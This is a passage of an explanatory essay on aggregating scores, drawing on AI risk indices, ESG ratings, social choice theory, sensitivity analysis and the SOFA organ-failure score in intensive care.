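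Most of the order stays the same, however. No model moves more than two places, and only 5 of the 153 pairs swap. Kendall's tau, the share of pairs that stay in the same order minus the share that swap, is 0.93, on a scale from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. So for these models, the choice between average and worst case matters a lot to a regulator with a fixed pass mark but little to a buyer who wants the safest model.

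The averaging rule can matter more in other rankings. *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026) ranks models by measures of their internal representations, taken after different lengths of text. For two of the measures, rankings based on the mean or median had correlations of 0.95 to 0.98 with the default ranking. Using the minimum instead lowered the correlation to 0.64 for one measure and −0.31 for the other, so the second ranking was partly reversed.

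The average view of the Systemic Risk Index also has a hidden weighting, with half going to the simulated deployment and half to the four rewordings combined. If all five versions counted equally, Gemma would score about 76.1 and Llama about 72.5, and they would no longer tie.

Worst-case scores also tend to fall as testers add trials, because each score is the minimum over noisy results. A model that behaves safely 95% of the time, whatever the wording, has a 77% chance of passing all of five trials, but a 36% chance with twenty and under 1% with a hundred, even though its behaviour is the same. Worst-case scores are therefore comparable only if every model gets the same number of trials. Otherwise, a lab that tests its model more thoroughly will tend to get a lower score.

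A minimum also picks up faults in the test, because one faulty version of an item can set the item's score, whereas an average would dilute it. Emmerson and colleagues had a person check 96 altered items without knowing how the models had done. Overall, 83% still tested the original harm, but for manipulation only 67% did. The check covered three of the five kinds of alteration, and if faults in the three are independent, about 42% of items would have at least one version that tests something else. One way to check a low minimum is to run the worst-scoring version of each item again with fresh samples and a human reader, since a real weakness should reappear.

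### Adding capability to the score

The capability slider in the Systemic Risk Index uses the formula *s*^(1−*w*) × (100 − *c*)^*w*, where *s* is the safety score, *c* the capability score and *w* the weight on capability. Suppose a strong model scores 80 on safety and 60 on capability, while a weak model scores 60 and 20.

| Weight on capability (*w*) | Strong model | Weak model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.0 | 60.0 |
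| 0.2 | 69.6 | 63.6 |
| 0.5 | 56.6 | 69.3 |
| 1 | 40.0 | 80.0 |

The strong model ranks as safer when the weight on capability is below about 0.29, because it behaves better. Above that, the weak model ranks as safer because it can do less. At a weight of 1, behaviour no longer counts and the least capable model ranks as safest. Experiments on the two models could not establish which weight is right unless someone also estimated how much harm each combination of capability and behaviour leads to.

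A deeper problem is that the scale treats zero as the most dangerous score. Misuse usually requires a model that is both able and willing to help, and Bengio and colleagues make a similar argument about loss of control. A formula for misuse risk should therefore give zero risk if either is missing. This one multiplies safety by lack of capability, so it gives the worst possible score if either of those is zero. A model with safety and capability scores of 0 would agree to every harmful request but be useless for all of them, yet at any setting between 0 and 1, the formula gives it the most dangerous score possible.

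The alternative is to multiply the two on a risk scale, as (100 − *s*)^(1−*w*) × *c*^*w*. The useless model then has a risk of zero, which makes more sense. The strong and weak models in the table would switch order at a weight of 0.39 instead of 0.29. But a safety score of 100 would give zero risk however capable the model was, and no finite set of tests can justify that much trust.

### Why company sustainability ratings disagree

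The best-studied case of rival scores for the same thing is ESG ratings, which investors use to compare companies on environmental, social and governance issues. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six rating agencies and found correlations of 0.38 to 0.71 between pairs of them. The agencies rarely rated a company in opposite ways, but they disagreed enough to make it hard to tell leaders from average performers.

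To find out why, the researchers obtained each agency's underlying indicators as well as its final ratings. They sorted the indicators into a common list of 64 attributes and used it to re-estimate the original ratings, so that they could compare the methods on equal terms. Then they split the disagreement into three parts:

- Scope, meaning that agencies include different attributes, accounted for 38%.
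- Measurement, meaning that agencies use different indicators for the same attribute, accounted for 56%.
- Weights, meaning that agencies give the same attributes different importance, accounted for 6%.

One agency might judge labour practices by staff turnover, for example, while another counts lawsuits. The researchers found that some of the disagreement over measurement was systematic, due to a "rater effect" in which an agency's overall view of a company influenced its marks in particular categories. Any AI scorecard that relies on expert judgement runs the same risk, since a reviewer who trusts a developer may read its security documents more favourably.

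The Systemic Risk Index shows a similar pattern on a small scale. If weapons counted double, Google's total would rise from 50.9 to 52.9. But if the weapons category used only the test with detailed requests, the total would be 41.8, and if it used only the one with crude requests, it would be 60.0. It is therefore more useful to debate what goes into a category than how much weight it gets. The 6% figure may not carry over to AI, though, because changing the weight of one attribute out of 64 makes little difference, while a bad set of weights can distort an index with four categories much more.

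AI test results also depend on the set-up, so measurements can differ even when everyone uses the same questions. *There Is No Neutral Harness* (2026) cites an experiment in which Alzahrani and colleagues varied the evaluation set-up behind a public leaderboard and models moved several places. It also cites evidence that answers to multiple-choice questions can depend on the order of the options.

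Berg (2025), in a later summary of *Aggregate Confusion*, attributes the persistent disagreement to the lack of a single measurable outcome for ESG ratings. Credit ratings predict whether a borrower fails to pay, which analysts can check. AI risk scores are in much the same position as ESG ratings for now. Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) still report a signal in noisy ESG ratings, especially in their relationship with stock returns. They oppose standardising the ratings because that would lock in an imperfect measure that companies could learn to manipulate. Their argument also applies to a single official AI risk index, at least until someone shows that it predicts harm.

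### Tests as voters

A designer who distrusts scales and weights might use only each model's rank on each test, not its score. In *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, Zhang and Hardt (2024) compare this to an election in which tests are voters and models are candidates, which lets them apply social choice theory, the study of how groups combine individual preferences.

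Its most famous result is a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1950. With three or more candidates, no method of combining rankings can always meet these four conditions:

- It produces a consistent overall ranking, whatever the individual rankings are.
- If every voter prefers one candidate to another, so does the overall ranking.
- The order of two candidates depends only on how voters rank those two.
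- No single voter always decides the result.

*Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) compares AI models using results from exam-style questions in 57 subjects. For formal logic, it ranks three models by accuracy, speed and brevity. GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and brevity, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and speed, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on speed and brevity. Each model beats one other on two of the three measures, so a majority vote across the measures produces a cycle and can't identify the best model. The researchers could find such cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects.

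Averaging the ranks avoids circular rankings but breaks the third condition, because adding a model can reverse the order of two others. On world history, Claude 3 Opus ranked above GPT-3.5 until the researchers added Llama 2, which was less accurate than every other model. Llama 2 was faster than Claude 3 Opus and slower than GPT-3.5, so adding it lowered only Claude's speed rank, which put GPT-3.5 ahead overall. Adding models could cause such a reversal in 44 of the 57 subjects. Similarly, a developer could drop on an AI risk leaderboard because somebody else released a mediocre model.

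Arrow's theorem covers every possible set of rankings, but real rankings are less chaotic. Across almost 200,000 combinations of models, measures and subjects, majority voting gave a consistent ranking 94% of the time, compared with 67% for random rankings. Components are safer to combine when they have more in common. Majority voting always gave a consistent ranking with three measures of accuracy, but did so 81% of the time with one measure of accuracy and two of efficiency.

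Zhang and Hardt found the same trade-off in seven benchmarks that average scores and eleven that combine rankings: the more the tests differed in how they ranked models, the more the overall ranking shifted after trivial changes. This is a problem for AI risk scores, because a good one should cover dangers that have little to do with each other.

Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to a plain mean of scores on a fixed scale, because the mean uses the scores themselves rather than only their order, and adding a model doesn't change the other models' totals. But the mean assumes that ten points on one test are worth ten on another, so the result still depends on how each test is scaled.

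The choice of rule also affects how easily a developer can cheat. Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, calculated how many tasks a developer would have to train a model on to put it in first place. For a benchmark of 24 reasoning tasks and 4,507 models, the typical model needed 13 tasks under a plain mean and 12 under a median. It needed 22 under the mean win rate, which averages the share of rivals that a model beats on each task. This rule counts a large win the same as a narrow one, so a few inflated scores do little to raise a model's position. But the mean win rate orders models in the same way as averaging their ranks, at least when there are no ties, so including a third model can also reverse the order of two others.

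### Running a sensitivity analysis

A sensitivity analysis recalculates a score under other reasonable choices and reports what changes. Some leaderboards change very little. *FinTrace* (2026), which tests how well 13 models use software tools for financial tasks, averages nine measures. Dropping each measure in turn, rebalancing the weights and replacing the mean with a median never swapped more than one pair of models in the ranking (Kendall's tau was at least 0.974).

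*Epistemic Stance Flexibility Probing* (2026) is a good model of how to report mixed results, because readers can see which parts of its ranking to rely on. It measures how far language models change their style when a prompt asks them to, using a formula with four constants that its researchers set by judgement. They report that the same four models came top and the same two came bottom under every combined rule they tried, but the order within the top three was an artefact of the weights.

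Researchers can test many possible weightings by drawing them at random. *What Comes Next?* (2026), a benchmark for systems that continue a story in text, pictures and speech, did this for its seven components. The resulting rankings had a median correlation of 0.988 with the equal-weight ranking, and 90% of the correlations fell between 0.940 and 0.997. Its researchers warn that how often a system comes first in such draws isn't the probability that it is the best. A system that comes first in 80% of draws isn't necessarily 80% likely to be the best, because that percentage depends on which weights someone chose to draw from.

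Another approach finds the weights that give each candidate its best possible rank. *Rank-optimal weighting* (2016) did this for the OECD's Better Life Index, which compares living conditions in different countries. If an AI system can't reach the top half under any weights, the choice of weights doesn't explain its low rank.

An analysis of an AI risk score should start by listing the choices on which informed people could reasonably differ: which tests to include, how to run them, whether to rescale, what weights to use and how to combine the results. Fixing this list before seeing the results helps prevent the analyst from picking variations that preserve a favoured result. The analyst should then vary the choices one at a time to find out which matter, and then together, because two changes that each leave a ranking intact can reverse it when combined. The simulation in CORTEX varies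 only the inputs, so its narrow spread of results is little evidence of how much the score depends on the weights and the formula.

Rankings should also be tested for sampling error. *Beyond Arrow* repeatedly drew new samples from the exam questions and recalculated every measure. Where the original ranking was consistent, the winner stayed the same in 87% of samples on average, but the whole ranking stayed the same in only 76%.

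As a small example, the table below uses the published category scores in the Systemic Risk Index to compare each company's published rank with its ranks under 14 alternative scoring methods. Four double the weight of one category, and four drop one category. The other six take a geometric mean, use only the lowest category score, apply min-max rescaling, apply z-scores, weight all 17 graded tests equally, or replace worst-case results with averages. The last column shows every rank a company could reach under any set of category weights.

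| Company | Published score | Published rank | Ranks under 14 alternatives | Ranks under any weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 73.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 67.5 | 2 | 2 | 2–3 |
| xAI | 59.6 | 3 | 3–4 | 2–4 |
| Z.ai | 59.3 | 4 | 3–4 | 2–4 |
| Google | 50.9 | 5 | 5–6 | 5–6 |
| Alibaba | 48.3 | 6 | 5–6 | 5–6 |
| Meta | 33.9 | 7 | 7–8 | 7–8 |
| DeepSeek | 31.6 | 8 | 7–8 | 7–8 |
| Mistral | 17.9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

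No choice of weights can move Anthropic from first place or Mistral from last, because Anthropic has the highest score in all four categories and Mistral the lowest. xAI leads Z.ai by only 0.3 points in the published ranking, and Z.ai is ahead in 10 of the 14 alternative calculations, so the index would be better listing both as third or fourth. Alibaba passes Google only when each company's lowest category score is used as its overall score, and DeepSeek passes Meta only when cyber offence is excluded. All of these alternatives use the same test results, and different tests could change the ranking much more.

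## In intensive care, how does the total score compare with the organ subscores?

Recalculating an AI risk score with different weights shows how stable the ranking is, but not which weights are right. Researchers would have to compare the scores with later harm to learn that, and they have no large record of harm from AI. Intensive care units do have large records of how ill patients were on arrival and whether they survived, so researchers can test a total score and its subscores against deaths.

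### How SOFA works

The Finnish study tested the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA), which dates from 1996. SOFA gives the brain, lungs, circulation, liver, kidneys and blood clotting each a subscore from 0 (normal or close to it) to 4 (severe failure), based on the worst reading in a 24-hour period. The total is the sum of the six subscores, from 0 to 24, so a point for the liver counts as much as a point for the brain.

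The current version is SOFA-2, which Ranzani, Singer and colleagues (2025) present in *Development and Validation of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA)-2 Score*. These are its main criteria for the mildest and the most severe dysfunction:

| Organ system | Main measurement | 1 point | 4 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain | Glasgow Coma Scale, from 3 (no response) to 15 (alert) | 13–14 | 3–5 |
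| Lungs | Oxygen in the blood relative to oxygen in the air breathed in | 300 mm Hg or less | 75 mm Hg or less, with breathing support |
| Circulation | Blood pressure, and drugs that support it | Mean pressure below 70 mm Hg, no drugs | High drug dose or mechanical support |
| Liver | Bilirubin, a waste product that the liver clears | Above 1.2 mg/dL | Above 12 mg/dL |
| Kidneys | Creatinine, a waste product that the kidneys clear | Above 1.2 mg/dL | Needs dialysis |
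| Blood clotting | Platelets per microlitre of blood | 150,000 or fewer | 50,000 or fewer |

Some of these criteria describe the patient's body and others describe the treatment. A patient can gain points for circulation by having low blood pressure or by being given a drug to raise it, so the score depends partly on how doctors usually treat patients.

SOFA's designers wanted a simple description of which organs were failing and how badly. Doctors and researchers now often use it to predict death, although Pölkki and colleagues point out that this was not its main purpose. Another standard score, the Acute Physiology and Chronic Health Evaluation (APACHE), is a prognostic tool that also accounts for age and long-term illness. SOFA gives no points for age because it measures only organ failure, but an 80-year-old is more likely to die than a 30-year-old with the same failing organs.

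### The 2025 revision

By the 2020s the original score, now called SOFA-1, no longer matched the drugs and machines in use. *Rationale and Methodological Approach Underlying the Development of SOFA-2* (Moreno, Rhodes and colleagues, 2025) describes how 60 experts revised it using a Delphi process, in which a panel votes in several rounds and discusses the results between them.

Ranzani and colleagues tested the panel's proposals on records of 3.34 million admissions to 1,319 intensive-care units in nine countries. About 270,000 of these patients (8.1%) died in the unit. For most of the measurements, an algorithm searched for the cut-offs that best separated patients who died from those who survived, and the researchers compared these with the experts' cut-offs. When the two sets differed, a committee decided. One of its rules put content validity (whether a measure captures what it is supposed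 to) ahead of how well the measure predicted death, so the designers did not aim for the highest possible AUROC.

The panel had also proposed subscores for the gut and the immune system, but the final version includes neither. In 406,469 Austrian admissions, the proposed gut score was not associated with death in the unit. For the immune system, the researchers examined white blood cell counts, and both very low and very high counts were associated with more deaths. However, the experts judged that these counts did not properly capture immune failure. Moreno and colleagues also cite insufficient data and the complexity of both systems. The total therefore leaves out two dangers that the designers couldn't yet measure well enough.

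The new score ranked patients slightly better than the old one, with an AUROC of 0.79 (confidence interval 0.76–0.81) against 0.77 (0.74–0.81), but the intervals overlap almost completely. The comparison covers about a million of the 3.34 million patients, because only five of the ten datasets had enough data to calculate a full total.

Several later studies tested SOFA-2 on other patients. *Predictive validity of daily sequential organ failure assessment (SOFA)-2 score* (Helleberg, Sundelin and colleagues, 2026) used 29,820 admissions in Stockholm and counted deaths up to 30 days after admission, including those outside intensive care. *Evaluation of SOFA-2 Score Performance Across Demographic Subgroups* covered 64,015 admissions at one hospital in Boston. Two studies included only patients with sepsis, which is organ failure caused by the body's response to an infection. *Does SOFA-2 improve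 mortality prediction in sepsis?* followed 222 patients at one centre, and *Impact of the updated SOFA-2 score on sepsis diagnosis and prognosis* analysed repeated scores from several hospitals with machine-learning models.

| Study | Patients | Outcome | SOFA-1 AUROC | SOFA-2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranzani and colleagues | General, five datasets | Death in the unit | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Helleberg and colleagues | General, Stockholm | Death within 30 days | 0.80 | 0.81 |
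| *Evaluation of SOFA-2 Score Performance* | General, Boston | Death in the unit | Not reported | 0.77 |
| *Impact of the updated SOFA-2 score* | Sepsis, several centres | Death in the unit | 0.720 | 0.743 |
| *Does SOFA-2 improve mortality prediction?* | Sepsis, one centre | Death in the unit | 0.843 | 0.845 |

The gain is tiny in most of these studies, and in both sepsis studies it could easily be chance. But in Stockholm only 24.5% of admissions had the same first-day total on both versions, and 60.2% had a lower one on SOFA-2. The changes had some relation to mortality, as 20.3% of patients died if their total went up, 14.3% if it stayed the same and 12.8% if it went down. Yet the AUROC measures only the order of patients, which stayed much the same.

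Doctors diagnose sepsis partly by a rise of two points on SOFA-1, but Helleberg and colleagues warn that this fixed cut-off may not apply to SOFA-2. The same problem arose with the worst-case view of the Systemic Risk Index.

### Whom the total ranks badly

An AUROC for all patients can hide poor results in some groups. In Boston, SOFA-2 had an AUROC of 0.85 for patients aged 18 to 44 but 0.72 for those aged 75 and over. It also predicted too few deaths among the older patients, as one would expect from a score that ignores age and frailty. The size of the error suggests that their true risk was about 14% when the score implied 10%. In Stockholm, the AUROC was 0.81 for trauma patients, who tended to be younger and healthier beforehand, and 0.72 for patients with sepsis.

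The total did worst among the sickest patients. Helleberg and colleagues separately analyzed 3,635 admissions with a SOFA-1 total of at least 10, of whom 44.7% died within 30 days. Among these, the AUROC was only 0.64 for SOFA-1 and 0.62 for SOFA-2. Part of the reason is that a general unit contains many easy comparisons, such as between someone recovering from planned surgery and someone with four failing organs, and few of these remain when everybody is gravely ill. An AI risk score could likewise look impressive on a mixture of weak and powerful models but be of little help in choosing between the most powerful ones.

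Missing tests also complicate the total. SOFA-2's rules generally give 0 points to an organ that nobody measured on the first day. Among the 116,481 patients in Ranzani and colleagues' data who had every measurement, 19.3% died, compared with 9.5% when the researchers included patients with gaps. Doctors run more tests on people who look very ill, so a missing result often means that nobody suspected a problem. In Stockholm, treating missing values as normal on the first day, and repeating the last known value after that, ranked patients better than estimating the missing values statistically. Treating missing results as normal would be riskier for AI, where a developer may skip a biology test because it is expensive or because the result would be embarrassing.

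### Which organ failures are most dangerous

Pölkki and colleagues tested whether a point means the same risk whichever organ it comes from. They counted an organ as failing if its subscore was 3 or 4 on the first day, and then used logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, to estimate how much each organ's failure raised the odds of death, adjusting for age, sex and the other organs.

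The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so a 10% risk means odds of 1 to 9. An odds ratio of 5 raises these to 5 to 9, which is a 36% risk. An odds ratio of 1.57 raises the risk only from 10% to 15%. Those were the highest and lowest results for death in hospital:

| Failing organ | Patients who died in hospital | Odds ratio, death in hospital | Odds ratio, death within 12 months |
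|---|---|---|---|
| Brain | 26.9% | 5.00 | 4.13 |
| Kidneys | 34.6% | 4.93 | 3.81 |
| Liver | 40.1% | 4.24 | 4.27 |
| Blood clotting | 34.8% | 4.04 | 3.24 |
| Lungs | 22.5% | 2.41 | 1.71 |
| Circulation | 14.9% | 1.57 | 1.05 |

Patients with liver failure died most often, but brain failure had the highest odds ratio for death. Liver failure rarely occurs alone, and failure of the liver, kidneys and clotting together was 44 times as common as it would have been if the three were independent. Some deaths among patients with liver failure therefore reflect their other organ failures. The odds ratio estimates liver failure's predictive weight, which is how much it adds to a prediction of death once the other failures are known.

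Among patients with two failing organs, the share who died in hospital also varied, from 25.7% to 65.2%, depending on which two were failing. Pairs that included the circulation had death rates of up to 45%, while most other pairs were above 50%. The most common set of three failures was the brain, lungs and circulation, and 41% of patients with it died, compared with 56% to 82% for other sets of three. So a count of failing organs, like a total score, can group together patients with very different risks of death.

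Equal weighting failed most clearly for circulation. Among patients with totals below 9, those with failing circulation died no more often than those with no failing organ. Pölkki and colleagues think changes in medical practice explain this. SOFA-1 gave 3 points for at least an hour of norepinephrine, a drug that raises blood pressure, even at a small dose, and 4 points for anything above 0.1 micrograms per kilogram per minute. Doctors now start such drugs earlier and use them less sparingly than in the 1990s, so many patients with 3 or 4 points are less ill than patients with the same subscore were then. A 1999 study, by contrast, found that circulation contributed more to bad outcomes than any other organ.

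SOFA-2 is meant to correct the inflation. A patient on 0.15 micrograms of norepinephrine and no similar drug gets 2 points, down from 4 under the old rules. In Ranzani and colleagues' data, the share of patients with the full 4 points for circulation fell from 8.1% to 3.6%. The total is still an unweighted sum, but SOFA-2 changes how ill a patient has to be to get each point, which also changes how much an organ counts.

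Within one organ, each point can add a different amount of risk. Finnish patients with 1 point for lungs or clotting died about as often as those with 0. Umemura, Yamakawa and colleagues (2022), in *Non-linear and Interaction Analyses of Biomarkers for Organ Dysfunctions as Predictive Markers*, looked at the underlying blood tests in 38,869 Japanese patients with sepsis. The risk of death rose steeply as creatinine climbed to about 3.5 mg/dL, but hardly rose further above 5. The researchers suggest that very high creatinine often reflects long-standing kidney disease rather than the current infection. For bilirubin, the risk levelled off at about 2 mg/dL, far below the 12 mg/dL needed for the fourth liver point.

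### How the weights vary between days and hospitals

If each organ were weighted by its odds ratio, other studies would give different weights from the Finnish one. Lam, Struja and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing how the components of the SOFA score change over time*, studied people who stayed in intensive care for at least a week, using one dataset from 208 American hospitals and another from a hospital in Boston. They estimated how much each extra point on an organ's subscore, on the first day and on the seventh, raised the odds of death.

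On the first day the liver subscore was the strongest predictor of death in both datasets, with an odds ratio of 1.3 per point. But by the seventh day the datasets differed. Across the 208 hospitals the brain was the strongest predictor, at 1.4 per point, and the lungs were the weakest, at 1.0, which means no effect. In Boston the lungs and circulation were the strongest, at 1.4, and the brain was the weakest, at 1.0. An odds ratio of 1.4 per point multiplies the odds of death by almost 4 over a subscore's whole scale, so the difference isn't trivial. Weights set from one dataset would have been badly wrong for the other.

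The results differ again in cardiac units. *Predictive value of individual Sequential Organ Failure Assessment sub-scores for mortality* (Jentzer, Bennett and colleagues, 2019) studied 1,214 patients in the cardiac unit of the Mayo Clinic, a hospital in Minnesota. The kidney subscore had the most weight in predicting death, followed by the circulation subscore, and the clotting subscore added nothing once the others were known.

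| Patients | Day | Strongest predictors | Weakest predictors |
|---|---|---|---|
| General, Finland (Pölkki and colleagues) | 1 | Brain, kidneys | Circulation |
| General, Stockholm (Helleberg and colleagues) | 1 | Brain | Liver, clotting |
| Cardiac, Minnesota (Jentzer and colleagues) | 1 | Kidneys, circulation | Clotting |
| Long stays, 208 US hospitals (Lam and colleagues) | 7 | Brain | Lungs, kidneys |
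| Long stays, Boston (Lam and colleagues) | 7 | Lungs, circulation | Brain |

These studies did not all measure predictive weight in the same way. For example, the Finnish study compared failing organs with organs that weren't failing, while the American studies estimated the effect of each point. These differences probably explain some of the variation, but not the contradiction between Lam and colleagues' two datasets, which they analysed identically.

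Results for sepsis are mixed as well. Pölkki and colleagues cite a study of 2,796 patients with sepsis in which clotting problems raised the risk more than other organ problems. Circulation problems raised it less, as in Finland. But in *Impact of the updated SOFA-2 score*, the circulation and lungs contributed strongly to the models' predictions. Umemura and colleagues found that the brain, circulation, clotting and kidneys each predicted death independently, but the liver did not. They left out the lungs because their records lacked the necessary measurements.

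The total becomes less useful later in a stay. In Stockholm, its AUROC declined from the second day onwards. Helleberg and colleagues suggest that after several days, survival depends less on the original crisis and more on frailty, earlier illness and complications. Patients who died or recovered quickly are also no longer in the group. Averaging the total over the whole stay works better than using the first day alone, with an AUROC of 0.83 in Stockholm and 0.87 in Ranzani and colleagues' data, but that average can't be calculated until the stay is over.

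The change in a patient's total is a surprisingly weak guide to their risk of death. In Stockholm, changes in the total had AUROCs below 0.6 for death within 30 days, although Pölkki and colleagues cite earlier research that found change to be the most reliable predictor. In the cardiac unit, 36.6% of patients whose total rose on the second day died, compared with 19.8% of the others still there. These results are compatible because only 13% of the cardiac patients had a rising total, so a rise could be a serious warning for them and still do little to rank everyone else.

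### The Glasgow Coma Scale

The brain subscore is itself based on a total. The Glasgow Coma Scale adds marks for opening the eyes (1 to 4), speaking (1 to 5) and moving (1 to 6), which reduces 120 possible combinations to 13 possible sums. Eighteen combinations add up to 9, for example, and they include every level of movement from none to obeying commands, though some of them must be rare in practice. SOFA-2 then sorts the sum into five bands and adds the result to the points for the other organs, so information is lost at three successive steps.

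The sum also causes problems when a doctor can't assess one of its parts. Suppose a patient can't speak because of a breathing tube and has eyes that are swollen shut, but can still reach towards a source of pain, which scores 5 for movement. If the doctor gives the minimum mark of 1 each for eyes and speech, the sum is 7, which counts as 3 points for the brain in SOFA-2. But under SOFA-2's rules, doctors use only the movement mark when they can't assess all three parts, and reaching towards pain then counts as 1 point. The movement mark alone describes this patient better than the sum does, because the marks for eyes and speech reflect the swelling and the tube and are poor evidence about the brain.

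Sedation creates a similar problem, and researchers have handled it differently. The Finnish and Stockholm studies used the last reliable assessment before sedation. Lam and colleagues assumed a normal score of 15 for everyone who was sedated or had a breathing tube, because hospitals record the scale inconsistently. That assumption could hide real brain damage in many of the sickest patients and may help explain why the brain subscore had no predictive weight in Boston. It can't be the whole explanation, because Lam and colleagues made the same assumption for the 208 hospitals, where the brain subscore was the strongest predictor on the seventh day. Still, as with company sustainability ratings, some of the disagreement about an organ's importance may come from differences in how researchers measure it.

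### Total, subscores and new weights on the same patients

The fairest way to compare a total with its subscores is to test them on the same people. Logistic regression makes the comparison precise. If *x*₁ to *x*₆ are the six subscores, a model that uses only the total is

ln(odds of death) = *a* + *b*(*x*₁ + *x*₂ + … + *x*₆)

and a model that uses the subscores separately is

ln(odds of death) = *a* + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*₆*x*₆

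Here ln is the natural logarithm, and the researchers estimate *a* and the *b*s from the data. The first model is the special case of the second in which all six weights are equal, so any improvement from the first to the second comes from letting the weights differ.

Jentzer and colleagues give results for both models, and for many other versions, on their 1,214 cardiac patients:

| Score on the first day | AUROC for death in hospital |
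|---|---|
| APACHE-III | 0.788 |
| Six subscores with new weights | 0.738 |
| Sum of four subscores (without liver and clotting) | 0.728 |
| SOFA total | 0.725 |
| Sum of three subscores (kidneys, circulation, brain) | 0.723 |
| Kidneys alone | 0.674 |
| Circulation alone | 0.669 |
| Lungs alone | 0.625 |
| Brain alone | 0.615 |
| Liver alone | 0.535 |
| Clotting alone | 0.531 |

The total score's AUROC is about 0.05 higher than that of the best single subscore, so combining organs clearly helps. Choosing new weights adds only 0.013 more. Even that is probably an overestimate, because the researchers estimated the weights and the AUROC from the same patients, and weights usually do a little worse on new ones.

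Dropping the liver and clotting subscores does not make the total less predictive, partly because they barely varied and so had little effective weight. Clotting had a standard deviation of 0.82 points, compared with 1.56 for the brain.

In this unit, adding information that SOFA lacks improved prediction more than reweighting its six organ subscores. APACHE-III, which includes information such as age and chronic illness, gained far more over the SOFA total than the new weights did. It also passed a standard calibration test that the SOFA total narrowly failed.

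These patients were the 12% of the unit's patients for whom doctors had measured all six organs, and they were unusually ill. Their average total was 8.1, compared with 2.9 for the rest, and a quarter of them died in hospital. The sum of four subscores had an AUROC of 0.83 in the unit's wider population and 0.73 in these patients, which again suggests that ranking patients is harder when all of them are very ill.

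The Stockholm study, which had far more patients, supports the same conclusion. The brain subscore alone had an AUROC of 0.73, which is good for a single organ but well below the total's 0.81. Helleberg and colleagues also compared models of daily scores using the Akaike Information Criterion, which measures how well a model fits the data, with a penalty for each extra weight. The model with separate subscores did better than the one with the total. So the total discards useful information, even though it ranks patients almost as well as could be expected from these six numbers.

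Equal weights may also do well because, in a logistic model, each point multiplies the odds of death rather than adding a fixed amount of risk. Ranzani and colleagues estimated that each SOFA-2 point multiplies the odds by 1.378, so five extra points multiply them by about 5. This fits organ failure reasonably well, since a failing organ is more dangerous to someone whose other organs are already failing.

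Umemura and colleagues tested for this kind of interaction and found that two damaged organs together raised the odds of death by more than the sum of their separate effects, especially for the kidneys and liver, the liver and clotting, and the brain and circulation. Some of that excess comes from multiplication. If each of two failures triples the odds, both together multiply them by 9, whereas adding the two increases would give only 5. But most pairs also interacted in the researchers' logistic models, which already allow for multiplication, although the threshold for significance was a lenient 20% instead of the usual 5%. The researchers suggest that these interactions may explain why the total rose almost in a straight line with deaths even though the individual blood tests did not.

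### How a good ranking can hide a wrong risk

A total score can rank patients well, and even be well calibrated overall, yet badly misestimate the risk for a particular profile of organ subscores. In an invented example of 1,000 patients, 800 have a low total and 200 have the same high total. Of those 200, half got most of their points for circulation and half for the brain.

| Group | Patients | Deaths | Risk according to the total | Actual risk |
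|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low total | 800 | 40 | 5% | 5% |
| High total, mostly circulation | 100 | 20 | 40% | 20% |
| High total, mostly brain | 100 | 60 | 40% | 60% |

The total score passes a simple calibration check, because 80 of the 200 patients with a predicted risk of 40% die. Yet it predicts twice the actual risk for one profile and a third less than the actual risk for the other. Using the actual risk of each profile would raise the AUROC only from 0.765 to 0.784. The gain is small because splitting the high group can only affect pairs in which both patients come from that group, and those make up 9% of the pairs that the AUROC compares. A small gain in AUROC, like the 0.013 in the cardiac unit, is therefore weak evidence that the profile doesn't matter.

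This is a problem for drug trials in intensive care, which often fail to detect any effect on deaths. Some researchers propose measuring changes in SOFA instead, but Pölkki and colleagues object that the total can't be an unbiased measure unless its components have comparable weights. A treatment that let doctors reduce norepinephrine sooner could improve the total by two points, and so could one that protected the kidneys. Both would count as equally good in the trial, although nothing in the Finnish data suggests that they would save equal numbers of lives. We can't work out the difference in deaths from the odds ratios either, because they show which patients tend to die, not what would happen if a drug changed one subscore.

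Reporting only profiles would also be a problem, because there are too many of them. Six organs with five levels each make 15,625 possible profiles, and 1,751 of these add up to 12. Many are so rare that even millions of admissions would include only a handful of patients with each. Pölkki and colleagues reduced the number to 64 by recording only whether each organ was failing, but some of those profiles were still very rare. For a patient with a rare profile, the total may be the doctor's best starting estimate, though it probably overstates the danger if most of the points come from a modest dose of norepinephrine. Early-warning scores on ordinary wards often have a safeguard that raises an alarm for a single extreme reading, whatever the total.

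## Do AI safety measures agree enough to be summed?

Adding up organ subscores is easier to defend than adding up AI safety results, because organ failures tend to occur together. AI risk scores add up results on refusing harmful requests, telling the truth, resisting hidden instructions and other behaviors, and a system that does well on one may not do well on the others. Whether the sum means anything depends on how the tests relate to each other and on what the designer wants the sum to measure.

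### Symptoms and ingredients

Psychometrics, the study of how to measure abilities and traits, offers two justifications for a sum. In a reflective measure, the components are symptoms of one underlying trait. The PHQ-9 questionnaire asks about nine symptoms of depression, and a person whose depression gets worse will usually score higher on most of them. *A critical review of scoring options for clinical measurement tools* writes the model as

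*y*ᵢ = *λ*ᵢ*η* + *ε*ᵢ

where *y*ᵢ is the score on component *i*, *η* is the trait, *λ*ᵢ is how strongly the trait affects that component, and *ε*ᵢ is error. Every component depends on *η*, so the components should correlate, and adding them up lets their errors partly cancel out.

In a formative index, the components together make up the thing measured, and they don't have to correlate. The EQ-5D, a standard measure of health, covers mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain and anxiety. Someone who breaks a leg is in worse health because they can't walk, whether or not they also become anxious. *Depicting patient-reported outcome measures within directed acyclic graphs*, which uses the EQ-5D as an example, distinguishes reflective from formative measures by the direction of causation. In a reflective measure the trait causes the answers, while in a formative one the answers determine the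 total.

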